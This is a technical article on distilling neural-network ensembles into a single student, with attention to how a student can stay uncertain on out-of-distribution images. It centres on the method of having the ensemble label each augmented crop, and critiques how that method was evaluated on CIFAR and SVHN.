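# Adding Synthetic or Out-of-Distribution Inputs During Distillation to Improve Uncertainty on Unseen Inputs

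## Uncertainty on unseen inputs, ensembles and distillation

Distillation with added inputs is a method for training a single neural network to give cautious predictions on inputs unlike its training data. It starts from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose predicted probabilities are averaged. On unfamiliar inputs, the average tends to be less confident than the individual members, but running every member for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of the ensemble, its teacher. However, the student is often more confident than its teacher on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have therefore also trained the student on inputs that they alter, generate or take from other datasets, using the ensemble's predictions as targets.

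### Why a classifier can be confident on an unfamiliar input

An image classifier computes one number, a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Because the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

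Training rewards a classifier only for using features that separate the known classes from one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the picture happens to contain a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the prediction can be confident even though the airplane looks like neither. The exponential in the softmax adds to the problem by turning modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%.

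Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, such a network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor. The network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, and the scaled input eventually stays inside one of them, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. The result does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

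Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, and 80.0% on SVHN, a set of photographed street-number digits. Confidence has some use as a warning signal because it falls on these unfamiliar images, but it is still far above the 10% that an even spread over ten classes would give.

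### Familiar, near and far inputs

An in-distribution, or familiar, input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, makes this precise by requiring that OOD inputs concentrate in regions with practically no probability under the familiar distribution. A car is therefore OOD for a classifier of animals. A blurred dog is classed as familiar in the benchmark because its correct label is still on the classifier's list, and a good classifier should still recognise it despite the shift in its appearance.

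OOD inputs differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because both sets show individual objects and come from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. SVHN is far-OOD because its digits differ from the training photographs in both meaning and low-level image statistics. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD and SVHN is still far-OOD.

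The same benchmark adds Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes, to the near group. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. The far group also contains MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). Larger experiments use ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.

For the CIFAR sets, "near" and "far" describe content and do not guarantee an order of difficulty. Hein and colleagues' network was more confident on SVHN, the far set, than on the near one.

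### Ensembles and the two parts of uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. Each of *M* networks starts from different random weights and trains on the whole dataset in a different random order. The prediction of the ensemble is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

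$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The members of an ensemble fit the training data about equally well, but training doesn't force them to agree on other inputs. When they disagree, their average prediction spreads over more classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, tested them on CIFAR-10, and found that uncertainty on the unfamiliar images rose as they added members. The effect depends on the input. In a similar test with digit classifiers and typeface letters, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

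Ensembles usually have five members. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tried up to 50 and found that five gave most of the benefit. To check whether the gain came merely from having more weights, they also tested single networks with twice as many filters, which were no better on heavily distorted images.

An ensemble also permits a finer account of its uncertainty. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, write the decomposition as

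$$\underbrace{H\big(\bar p\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H\big(p_m\big)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and reflects inputs that are ambiguous in themselves. Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. This difference is known in information theory as mutual information, and it is above zero only if the members disagree.

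If one member of a two-member ensemble predicts (0.9, 0.1) over two classes and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which leaves 0.368 for knowledge uncertainty. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total are the same, but all 0.693 nats are data uncertainty. The two cases can't be told apart from the average alone, which is what an ordinary student learns during distillation.

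The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard for OOD detection, but the split has known defects. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects several from earlier work, including that knowledge uncertainty is not highest under complete ignorance. A simple calculation gives only 0.193 nats of knowledge uncertainty when the members' predictions for two classes are spread evenly over every possible probability, but 0.693 when two members are certain of opposite classes. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, add that the two parts are highly correlated in practice and that the knowledge part shrinks as networks grow. Larger ensembles reduce the shrinkage.

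Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because both parts of the split measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and that uncertainty can be low for an input that belongs to no known class. It can also be justifiably high for familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet pictures that show several of its classes at once. Li and colleagues also argue that knowledge uncertainty must shrink as familiar training data accumulates, however many unfamiliar inputs exist. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made a Bayesian classifier worse at OOD detection, until it approached a single ordinary network. The objection seems right in principle, and it limits what any student can learn from an ensemble. Even so, ensembles usually detect OOD inputs better than a single network on standard benchmarks.

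### Distillation

An ensemble of *M* networks needs *M* forward passes (computations from input to prediction) for each input, and memory for *M* sets of weights, which may be too much for a phone or a car. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators and proposed using the ensemble only during training. The ensemble predicts probabilities for a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, and a single student network trains to match them. The ensemble can then be discarded, and each prediction takes one forward pass.

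The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, summed over the transfer set *X*:

$$L=\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{c}p_T(c\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_T(c\mid x)}{p_S(c\mid x)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's averaged prediction and $p_S$ the student's. The loss is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the student gives a low probability to a class that the teacher gives a high probability. If the teacher predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the student (0.9, 0.1), the loss is 0.511 nats. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by the teacher's own entropy. That term doesn't depend on the student's weights, so training is the same. Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher.

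The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label does. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot. Ratios between tiny probabilities hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues introduced a temperature *T* that enlarges them:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

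With logits $z$ of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A temperature of 4 gives 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. Many implementations add a second loss on the true labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the distillation loss roughly in proportion to 1/*T*², so these implementations multiply that loss by *T*² to keep the two losses balanced.

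Distillation preserves accuracy well. In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, a single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten 61.1%, and a student of that ensemble 60.8%. Distillation preserves uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs less reliably, because the loss is computed only on the transfer set. Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, found that students trained on CIFAR-10 came close to their teachers on familiar images but were more confident than their teachers on unfamiliar images from SVHN. To address this, they altered the training images and had the teacher label the altered versions.

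### Scores, and what each can miss

An OOD detector assigns each input a single score, usually the entropy or negated confidence of the prediction, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 85.0% against SVHN and 85.6% against CIFAR-100, using confidence as the score.

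AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be high even when a network is badly overconfident. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave 91% confidence to noise, yet its AUROC on that noise was 90%. AUROC also doesn't show what separated the two sets of images. Zhang and colleagues excluded some popular test sets because visible resizing artefacts made detection trivial.

A recent benchmark gives a sense of scale. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, report the following AUROCs, in percent:

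| Training data and method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet, single network | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 |

The ensemble's lead ranges from under one point to about four. A student that copied its teacher faithfully might gain roughly as much, or perhaps less, because the benchmark uses knowledge uncertainty to score methods that provide it, and an ordinary student does not.

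**The false positive rate at 95% detection** (FPR@95) measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then count the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. Li and colleagues set it to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count the OOD inputs it also accepts. Figures from the two conventions are not comparable. Neither FPR@95 nor AUROC reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false positive rate, about 98% of its alarms will be false.

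**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, where *y* is the true label. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. It penalizes confident errors heavily, so giving the true class a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9 nats. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, penalizes such errors less. Both scores require a true label from the list of classes, which an image of a new class does not have, so they can only measure predictions on familiar or distorted inputs.

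**Expected calibration error** (ECE) has the same restriction. To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A network that assigned 10% probability to each of ten equally common classes for every image would have an ECE of zero, but its predictions would be useless.

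Low calibration error on familiar data does not show that a model can detect OOD inputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by a single constant chosen on held-out familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues found that its benefit shrinks as images become more distorted. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 87.2% to 87.4%. Label smoothing, another calibration method, which trains on slightly softened labels, lowered it to 76.7%. The results are less clear on ImageNet, where temperature scaling reached 78.8% on near-OOD inputs, slightly above the ensemble.

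Entropy histograms show how many OOD inputs received each level of entropy, and they require no labels. Englesson and Azizpour relied on them for their SVHN results. A histogram further to the right looks better, but a network can produce one by being less certain about everything, including familiar images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling produced higher entropy on SVHN than any other method they tried, including ensembles.

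## The procedure: the teacher labels the augmented image

Englesson and Azizpour presented their method at an ICML workshop in 2019. They wanted a single network whose predictions stay close to the ensemble's average on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To improve the student's predictions on unfamiliar inputs, they changed only its training targets and kept the images the same.

### One label per crop

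Researchers usually train image classifiers with data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time the network receives it. The usual alterations for the CIFAR datasets are mild. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, the 2016 paper that introduced the type of network Englesson and Azizpour used, applied only small shifts and mirroring to CIFAR images, as its appendix describes. Englesson and Azizpour similarly added a border to each image, cropped it at a random position, and randomly flipped it from left to right.

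In distillation, each altered image needs a target. According to Englesson and Azizpour, the usual practice is to reuse the ensemble's prediction for the original image as the target for every altered version. This saves computation because the ensemble has to process each image only once. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, give that saving as one reason researchers are tempted to use stored predictions.

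Reusing a human label in this way is harmless, since a mirrored truck is still a truck. The ensemble's probabilities are another matter, because they can shift when a crop removes part of the object. Englesson and Azizpour therefore query the ensemble again on the altered image. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the *M* members of the ensemble on the labelled training images.
2. Take a batch of training images, then crop and flip each one at random.
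3. Run every member of the ensemble on the altered images and average their probabilities. These averages are the targets.
4. Run the student on the same altered images and compute the KL divergence from the targets to its predictions.
5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that divergence, leaving the ensemble unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh crops until training ends, then discard the ensemble.

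The usual practice differs only in step 3, where the ensemble runs on the originals. If $a(x)$ stands for an altered version of the image $x$, the two losses for one image are

$$L_{\text{usual}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid a(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid a(x))\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid a(x))\big)$$

The student's input is $a(x)$ in both procedures, but the new one adds information about the teacher. The student learns how the ensemble's answer varies across versions of a photograph, whereas the usual loss teaches it to give one answer for all of them.

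Obtaining this information takes more computation. Englesson and Azizpour trained their students for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the training set. With 15 networks in the ensemble, labelling every crop afresh takes 37,500 passes of a network over the data, against 15 for stored labels. Mild augmentation produces few distinct images, so the ensemble could label each one once and store the predictions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a common setting for CIFAR-10, a border of four pixels on each side, which allows 81 window positions. Flipping doubles this to 162 versions of each image. Englesson and Azizpour do not give the width of their border, but if it were four pixels, storing the predictions would reduce the ensemble's work to 2,430 passes.

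*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) had already queried a teacher on altered inputs. The teacher was made of successive snapshots of one network, whose weights kept changing because the training procedure added noise to each update. The paper pointed out that a student's training inputs need no true labels, since the teacher supplies the targets, and that the choice of inputs determines where the student will be accurate. For handwritten digits, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues added noise to the training images and had the teacher label the noisy versions. The noise had a standard deviation of only about 1/2000 of the pixel range. The student misclassified 1.31% of familiar test digits, against 1.27% for the teacher and 1.54% for an ordinary network.

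Englesson and Azizpour cite this work but undersell it by describing it as standard distillation. Their own contribution was to apply the idea to the crops and flips that most image classifiers already use, and to examine the effect on images from another dataset. Later experiments by Beyer and colleagues support querying the teacher on the same image that the student receives, but they measured accuracy rather than uncertainty.

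### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble of three classifiers labels images as airplane, bird or ship. On a photograph of an airplane, the members' average prediction is (0.98, 0.012, 0.008), with an entropy of 0.11 nats. After a crop removes the tail and part of a wing, the members predict (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.43, 0.37). Their average is now (0.50, 0.33, 0.17), with an entropy of 1.01 nats. The maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats, so the ensemble is now almost as uncertain as it can be.

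Consider a student that still predicts (0.98, 0.012, 0.008) on the crop. Under the usual practice this is exactly the target, and the loss is zero. With the ensemble's prediction for the crop as the target, the loss is

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.98}+0.33\ln\frac{0.33}{0.012}+0.17\ln\frac{0.17}{0.008}\approx 1.28\ \text{nats}$$

The term for the airplane class is negative, and nearly all of the loss comes from the two classes the student gave almost no probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the target's, which is 0.48 for airplane and −0.318 and −0.162 for the other two classes. A training step therefore lowers the airplane logit and raises the other two, which makes the student less confident on this crop.

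The usual practice also penalises a student for matching the ensemble. If the student predicted (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) on the crop, as the ensemble does, the stored target would give it a loss of 0.60 nats, and training would push its confidence back up.

| Target for the crop | Loss if the student stays confident | Loss if the student matches the ensemble on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's prediction for the original | 0 | 0.60 |
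| Ensemble's prediction for the crop | 1.28 | 0 |

The members' individual predictions on the crop have an average entropy of 0.80 nats, so about 0.22 of the averaged target's 1.01 nats is knowledge uncertainty. The student still cannot learn this split from the averaged target.

The example is deliberately extreme. With a four-pixel border, a window on a 32-by-32 image keeps at least 28 by 28 of the original pixels, or 77%. The ensemble's members had probably trained on similar crops with the true labels as targets, since Englesson and Azizpour describe a single form of augmentation for all their CIFAR networks. The ensemble's prediction for most crops is therefore likely to be close to its prediction for the original image. Englesson and Azizpour do not report how much the predictions varied across crops, so it is hard to say how much new information the student received.

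### Natural and unnatural inputs

Englesson and Azizpour define an OOD input as one that has practically no probability together with any of the known classes:

$$O=\{x : P(x,y)\approx 0 \ \text{for every known class } y\}$$

They divide this set by $P(x)$, the probability of encountering the input, whether or not it belongs to a known class. A natural OOD input has a $P(x)$ above some small threshold. Their example is a photograph of a car given to a classifier of cats and dogs. An unnatural OOD input has a $P(x)$ of almost zero, so it would hardly ever occur unless someone constructed it.

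Unnatural inputs matter mainly for defence against adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. For such inputs, Englesson and Azizpour point to the adversarial training that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried in their ensembles. This method shifts every pixel by about 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image with the original label. In the test of digit classifiers on letters, it made the entropy rise slightly faster as the ensemble grew. Englesson and Azizpour did not test their own method on unnatural inputs.

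For natural inputs, Englesson and Azizpour cite Li and Hoiem's (2018) *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, which uses an ensemble to label a separate collection of images and trains the student on these as well as on the original set. However, Li and Hoiem study a different kind of unfamiliar input. Their typical test image shows a dog of a breed missing from the training data. This image still has a correct label and is not OOD by Englesson and Azizpour's definition. Li and Hoiem explicitly set aside cases such as a pizza shown to a cat-dog classifier, which is OOD by that definition.

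Crops and flips do not fit the definition of OOD inputs either. Englesson and Azizpour offer them as an approach to natural OOD inputs, but they chose transformations that keep an image realistic, and a shifted or mirrored truck still belongs to the truck class. The transfer set therefore contains no OOD inputs. The method works only if a student that follows the ensemble more closely around the training photographs also follows it more closely on images of other things. Englesson and Azizpour do not explain why this should happen and leave the theory of distillation's effects to future work.

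Malinin and colleagues note that an ensemble's members typically disagree less on their own training data than on held-out data. Crops of the training images closely resemble the originals, so training on them may expose the student to little of the disagreement it is supposed to learn to reproduce.

### The experiment

The main test used ensembles of 15 residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The ensemble members had 32 layers for CIFAR-10 and 110 for CIFAR-100, and each student had the same depth as the members of its ensemble. Englesson and Azizpour compared predictions on SVHN, the street-number digits, from the ensemble, an ordinary student, and a student trained with the new targets.

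Englesson and Azizpour trained the teachers for only 85 epochs. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 82, the teachers' negative log-likelihood on validation data began to get worse even though their accuracy was still improving. The students showed no such decline over 2,500 epochs. They took this as a sign that soft targets act as a regulariser, keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. Englesson and Azizpour set aside part of the training images to choose settings by negative log-likelihood, and did not retrain on the full set afterwards.

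The only measure on SVHN was the entropy histogram. The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats with ten classes and 4.61 with a hundred. Englesson and Azizpour report that the new targets noticeably improved on the overconfident ordinary student, but they give no average entropy or other figure for the size of the improvement.

### Larger students and sharper targets

The same paper proposes several changes to distillation for familiar images. One is to make the student larger than the individual members of its ensemble, on the grounds that a spread of probabilities is harder to learn than a single label. Another is to sharpen the targets by mixing in the true label:

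$$q=(1-\alpha)\,p_T+\alpha\,\delta_y$$

Here $\delta_y$ gives all the probability to the true class and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. On CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of 15 networks, Englesson and Azizpour obtained these results on familiar test images:

| Model | Error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 20.95 | 0.743 |
| Student, same depth as members | 22.92 | 0.819 |
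| Same student, sharpened targets (α = 0.1) | 23.24 | 0.826 |
| Student, one and a half times as deep | 22.16 | 0.786 |
| Deeper student, sharpened targets (α = 0.1) | 22.26 | 0.792 |

The deeper student closed a little under half of the gap in negative log-likelihood. It is slower than a small student but takes far less compute than running 15 networks. Sharpening did not help. On CIFAR-10, a large student with a small teacher had a negative log-likelihood of about 0.157 whether α was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Making the student deeper consistently improved its predictions there, while making the ensemble's members deeper had no significant effect on the student.

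A further change, used only when the ensemble misclassifies a training image, mixes just enough of the true label into the ensemble's prediction to make the true class the most probable. If the ensemble gives 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the right one, the mixing weight must exceed 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. This change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.922 to 0.920, which Englesson and Azizpour call a small improvement. Without the change, the standard deviation between runs was 0.007, so the difference could easily be chance.

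### What the histograms leave open

Higher entropy on SVHN is useful for detection only if entropy on familiar images rises less. Suppose three familiar images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 nats, and three SVHN images have entropies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The SVHN image has the higher entropy in seven of the nine pairs, which is an AUROC of 78%. If a new student adds 0.4 nats to every SVHN image, AUROC rises to 100% when the familiar entropies stay the same, but remains 78% when they also rise by 0.4. Both cases produce the same SVHN histogram, so we can't tell from that histogram alone whether detection improved.

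Englesson and Azizpour report no AUROC for the student trained on the new targets. They also don't report its entropy histogram, error or negative log-likelihood on familiar images. These omissions matter more than they would for a method that trained on OOD images, because every new target here belongs to a familiar image. Where the ensemble is unsure about a crop, the new target has higher entropy than the old one. Training on such targets most directly makes the student less certain about familiar images, and any effect on SVHN is indirect.

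Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose ensembles served as the teachers, had already made suitable comparisons. They had placed histograms for known and unknown classes side by side. They had also tested digit classifiers on a mixture of digits and letters, measuring accuracy only on predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. A student that had merely become less confident about everything would gain little on this second test, because its correct predictions would fall below the threshold along with its mistakes.

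A histogram is also a weak measure of fidelity because it pools all the images. A student could produce the same histogram as its teacher while being uncertain about different images. Comparing the two predictions image by image would reveal this difference. For example, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) averages the KL divergence from teacher to student over the test images.

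Englesson and Azizpour may have sharpened the targets of both students or of the ordinary student alone, which complicates the comparison between them. The caption to the SVHN histograms describes the ordinary student as trained with sharper targets, mixed with the true label, but describes the other only as using image transformations. It gives no value for α. Sharpening itself lowers entropy. In the worked example, an α of 0.2 would change the crop's target to (0.60, 0.264, 0.136) and reduce its entropy from 1.01 to 0.93 nats. If only the ordinary student had sharpened targets, part of its extra confidence on SVHN could come from the sharpening, and the benefit of labelling the crops would be smaller than it appears.

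Englesson and Azizpour tested OOD inputs from only one dataset, SVHN, which is far-OOD. They did not try a near-OOD set, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 student. On OOD inputs, they compared their student only with the ensemble and ordinary distillation. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates on OOD samples therefore goes well beyond the experiment. Malinin and colleagues later obtained a contrasting result for ordinary students trained with added images, though they stress that their setup and evaluation were very different.

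The paper seems to show only that labeling each crop with the ensemble's prediction for that crop probably made the students less confident on SVHN, by an unknown amount. This is not yet evidence of better OOD detection, but it would be useful in a system that acts on the probabilities themselves, such as one that refers a case to a person when confidence falls below 90%.

Englesson and Azizpour add that more aggressive transformations, which usually harm ordinary training, helped their students. They do not name the transformations, give any figures, or say whether the benefit was in accuracy or in uncertainty. Their claim is still plausible. A severe crop of an airplane photo may contain only sky, but ordinary training would still label it "airplane" with full confidence. An ensemble that receives the same crop can spread its probability over several classes, so the student does not learn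 false certainty. Stronger transformations should also move the images further from the ensemble's training data, where its members can disagree more.

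## Theory and toy data: what a student learns beyond its training inputs

The distillation loss does not guarantee that a student matching the ensemble on altered training images will be more cautious about images of other things. Many different students can match the teacher on the transfer set while disagreeing on inputs outside it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number *x* and there are two classes. Each network outputs one logit *z*, and the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns it into the probability of the first class. An ensemble has two members, with logits

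$$f_1(x)=4x,\qquad f_2(x)=4x-6\max(0,\,x-1)$$

All the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, where the two ensemble members are identical. Past *x* = 1, the second member's logit bends downwards. At *x* = 3, the first member's logit is 12 and the second's is 0, so their probabilities are 0.999994 and 0.5, and the ensemble's average is 0.75.

Now take a family of students that differ only in a number *c*, which sets how sharply they bend at *x* = 1:

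$$s_c(x)=4x-c\,\max(0,\,x-1)$$

Up to *x* = 1 the second term is zero, so every student in the family matches the ensemble exactly and has zero loss. The gradient with respect to *c* is also zero, so training leaves *c* at its initial value. A student with *c* = 0 gives 0.999994 at *x* = 3, and the training loss does not penalize this.

Once the transfer set includes *x* = 3, with the ensemble's 0.75 as the target, the student with *c* = 0 has a loss of 2.44 nats at that point, and only *c* = 5.45 brings the loss to zero.

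| Input | Ensemble | Student with *c* = 0 | Student with *c* = 5.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = −3 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |
| *x* = 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| *x* = 2 | 0.94 | 0.9997 | 0.93 |
| *x* = 3 | 0.75 | 0.999994 | 0.75 |
| *x* = 10 | 0.50 | above 0.999999 | 0.0001 |

With the new input added, the student matches the ensemble at *x* = 3 and nearly matches it at *x* = 2, which lies between the old inputs and the new one. At *x* = 10 the student is almost certain of the second class while the ensemble is undecided, because the student's logit keeps falling in a straight line. A more flexible student, whose logit could bend again at *x* = 3, could also match the ensemble at *x* = 10. If its logit then continued in a straight line, it would reach about −14 at *x* = 100.

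The ensemble stays at 0.5 because its members confidently predict opposite classes. A single ReLU student can't match this at every distance from the data, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that its confidence approaches 100% far away. The theorem also applies to each ensemble member, but not to an average of members that favour different classes. If inputs are unbounded, adding distillation points can therefore only move the student's overconfidence further from the data.

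Stanton and colleagues call this the problem of identifiability: the transfer set does not distinguish students that copy the teacher faithfully from students that do not. In theory, they point out, any additional inputs should help, since a student that matches its teacher on more inputs is more likely to match it elsewhere. They confirmed this on a small scale with LeNet-5, a small network, as the teacher, trained on only 200 handwritten digits. A student of the same design learned from the teacher's predictions on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student chose the same class as the teacher on over 99% of test digits. With larger networks, training often fails to match the student to its teacher even on the transfer set.

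### Linear students

For one kind of student, a modest transfer set does settle everything. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied two-class classifiers whose logit is a weighted sum of the *d* numbers in the input. Let $w_*$ be the teacher's weights and let the columns of *X* be the *n* transfer inputs. A student that starts with all its weights at zero ends, almost surely, with

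$$\hat w=\begin{cases}w_* & n\ge d\\ X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}w_* & n<d\end{cases}$$

The second line is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions the transfer inputs cover. If the teacher's weights are (2, 3) and the only transfer input is (1, 0), the student learns (2, 0). On the input (0, 1), the teacher gives a probability of 0.95 and the student gives 0.5.

This student is uncertain in the direction missing from its training data only because its weights started at zero. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for any starting weights, the student keeps them in every direction the data do not cover. Had the second weight started at −5, the student would give (0, 1) a probability of 0.007, and that confidence would come from its initialisation, not from the teacher.

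The problem disappears with *d* inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so by this count a linear student would have more than enough data to copy a linear teacher on every input. The trouble in the one-dimensional example comes from the bend, which doesn't show up in inputs below *x* = 1. The theorem also does not cover ensembles, even those with linear members, because the average of several sigmoids is generally not a sigmoid of a weighted sum.

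Real students are neither linear nor completely unconstrained. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) makes a similar argument for the linear case. It also finds that students of real networks inherit some of their teachers' knowledge about other domains, but cannot fully explain why. This is consistent with the identifiability argument, which shows that the loss does not determine the student's behaviour away from the training inputs. The student's architecture and the path that gradient descent takes also shape that behaviour, and may happen to bring it closer to the teacher's.

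### Covering the whole input space

If a student is reliable only where it has trained, an obvious remedy is to train it on inputs from the whole region of interest. Korattikara and colleagues did this in a toy problem with two classes of ten points each in the plane. An ordinary network trained on the 20 points assigned nearly all the probability to one class even in the far corners of the plot. The teacher consisted of about 1,000 sampled versions of a network with ten hidden units. Korattikara and colleagues drew the student's inputs at random from the whole square between −10 and 10 on each axis so that the student would also be accurate far from the original training data.

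They measured each model's KL divergence from a reference that used 20,000 samples from a slower and more accurate method:

| Model | Number of weights | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 | 0.246 |
| Teacher | 40,000 | 0.007 |
| Student, same size as one teacher network | 40 | 0.031 |
| Student, 100 hidden units | 400 | 0.014 |
| Student, two layers of ten units | 140 | 0.009 |

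The best student came almost as close to the reference as a teacher with nearly 300 times as many weights. The smallest student did worse because an average of many networks is a more complicated function than any one of them. Vadera and Marlin (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty*, also found that a student with the teacher's architecture can fail to match the teacher when the teacher is more uncertain.

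Korattikara and colleagues compared the models on a grid of points. If the grid spanned the same square as the student's inputs, the results measure how well the student copied its teacher inside that square, not outside it.

The method is also impractical in many dimensions. Even if each number in a CIFAR image could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ possible images. Korattikara and colleagues recommend sampling near the training data in such cases. To predict house prices from 13 features, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the training inputs. The student's average log-likelihood on test data was −2.350, close to the teacher's −2.306 and better than an ordinary network's −2.764. However, these test data were familiar, and the paper has no comparable test of unfamiliar inputs outside the toy problems.

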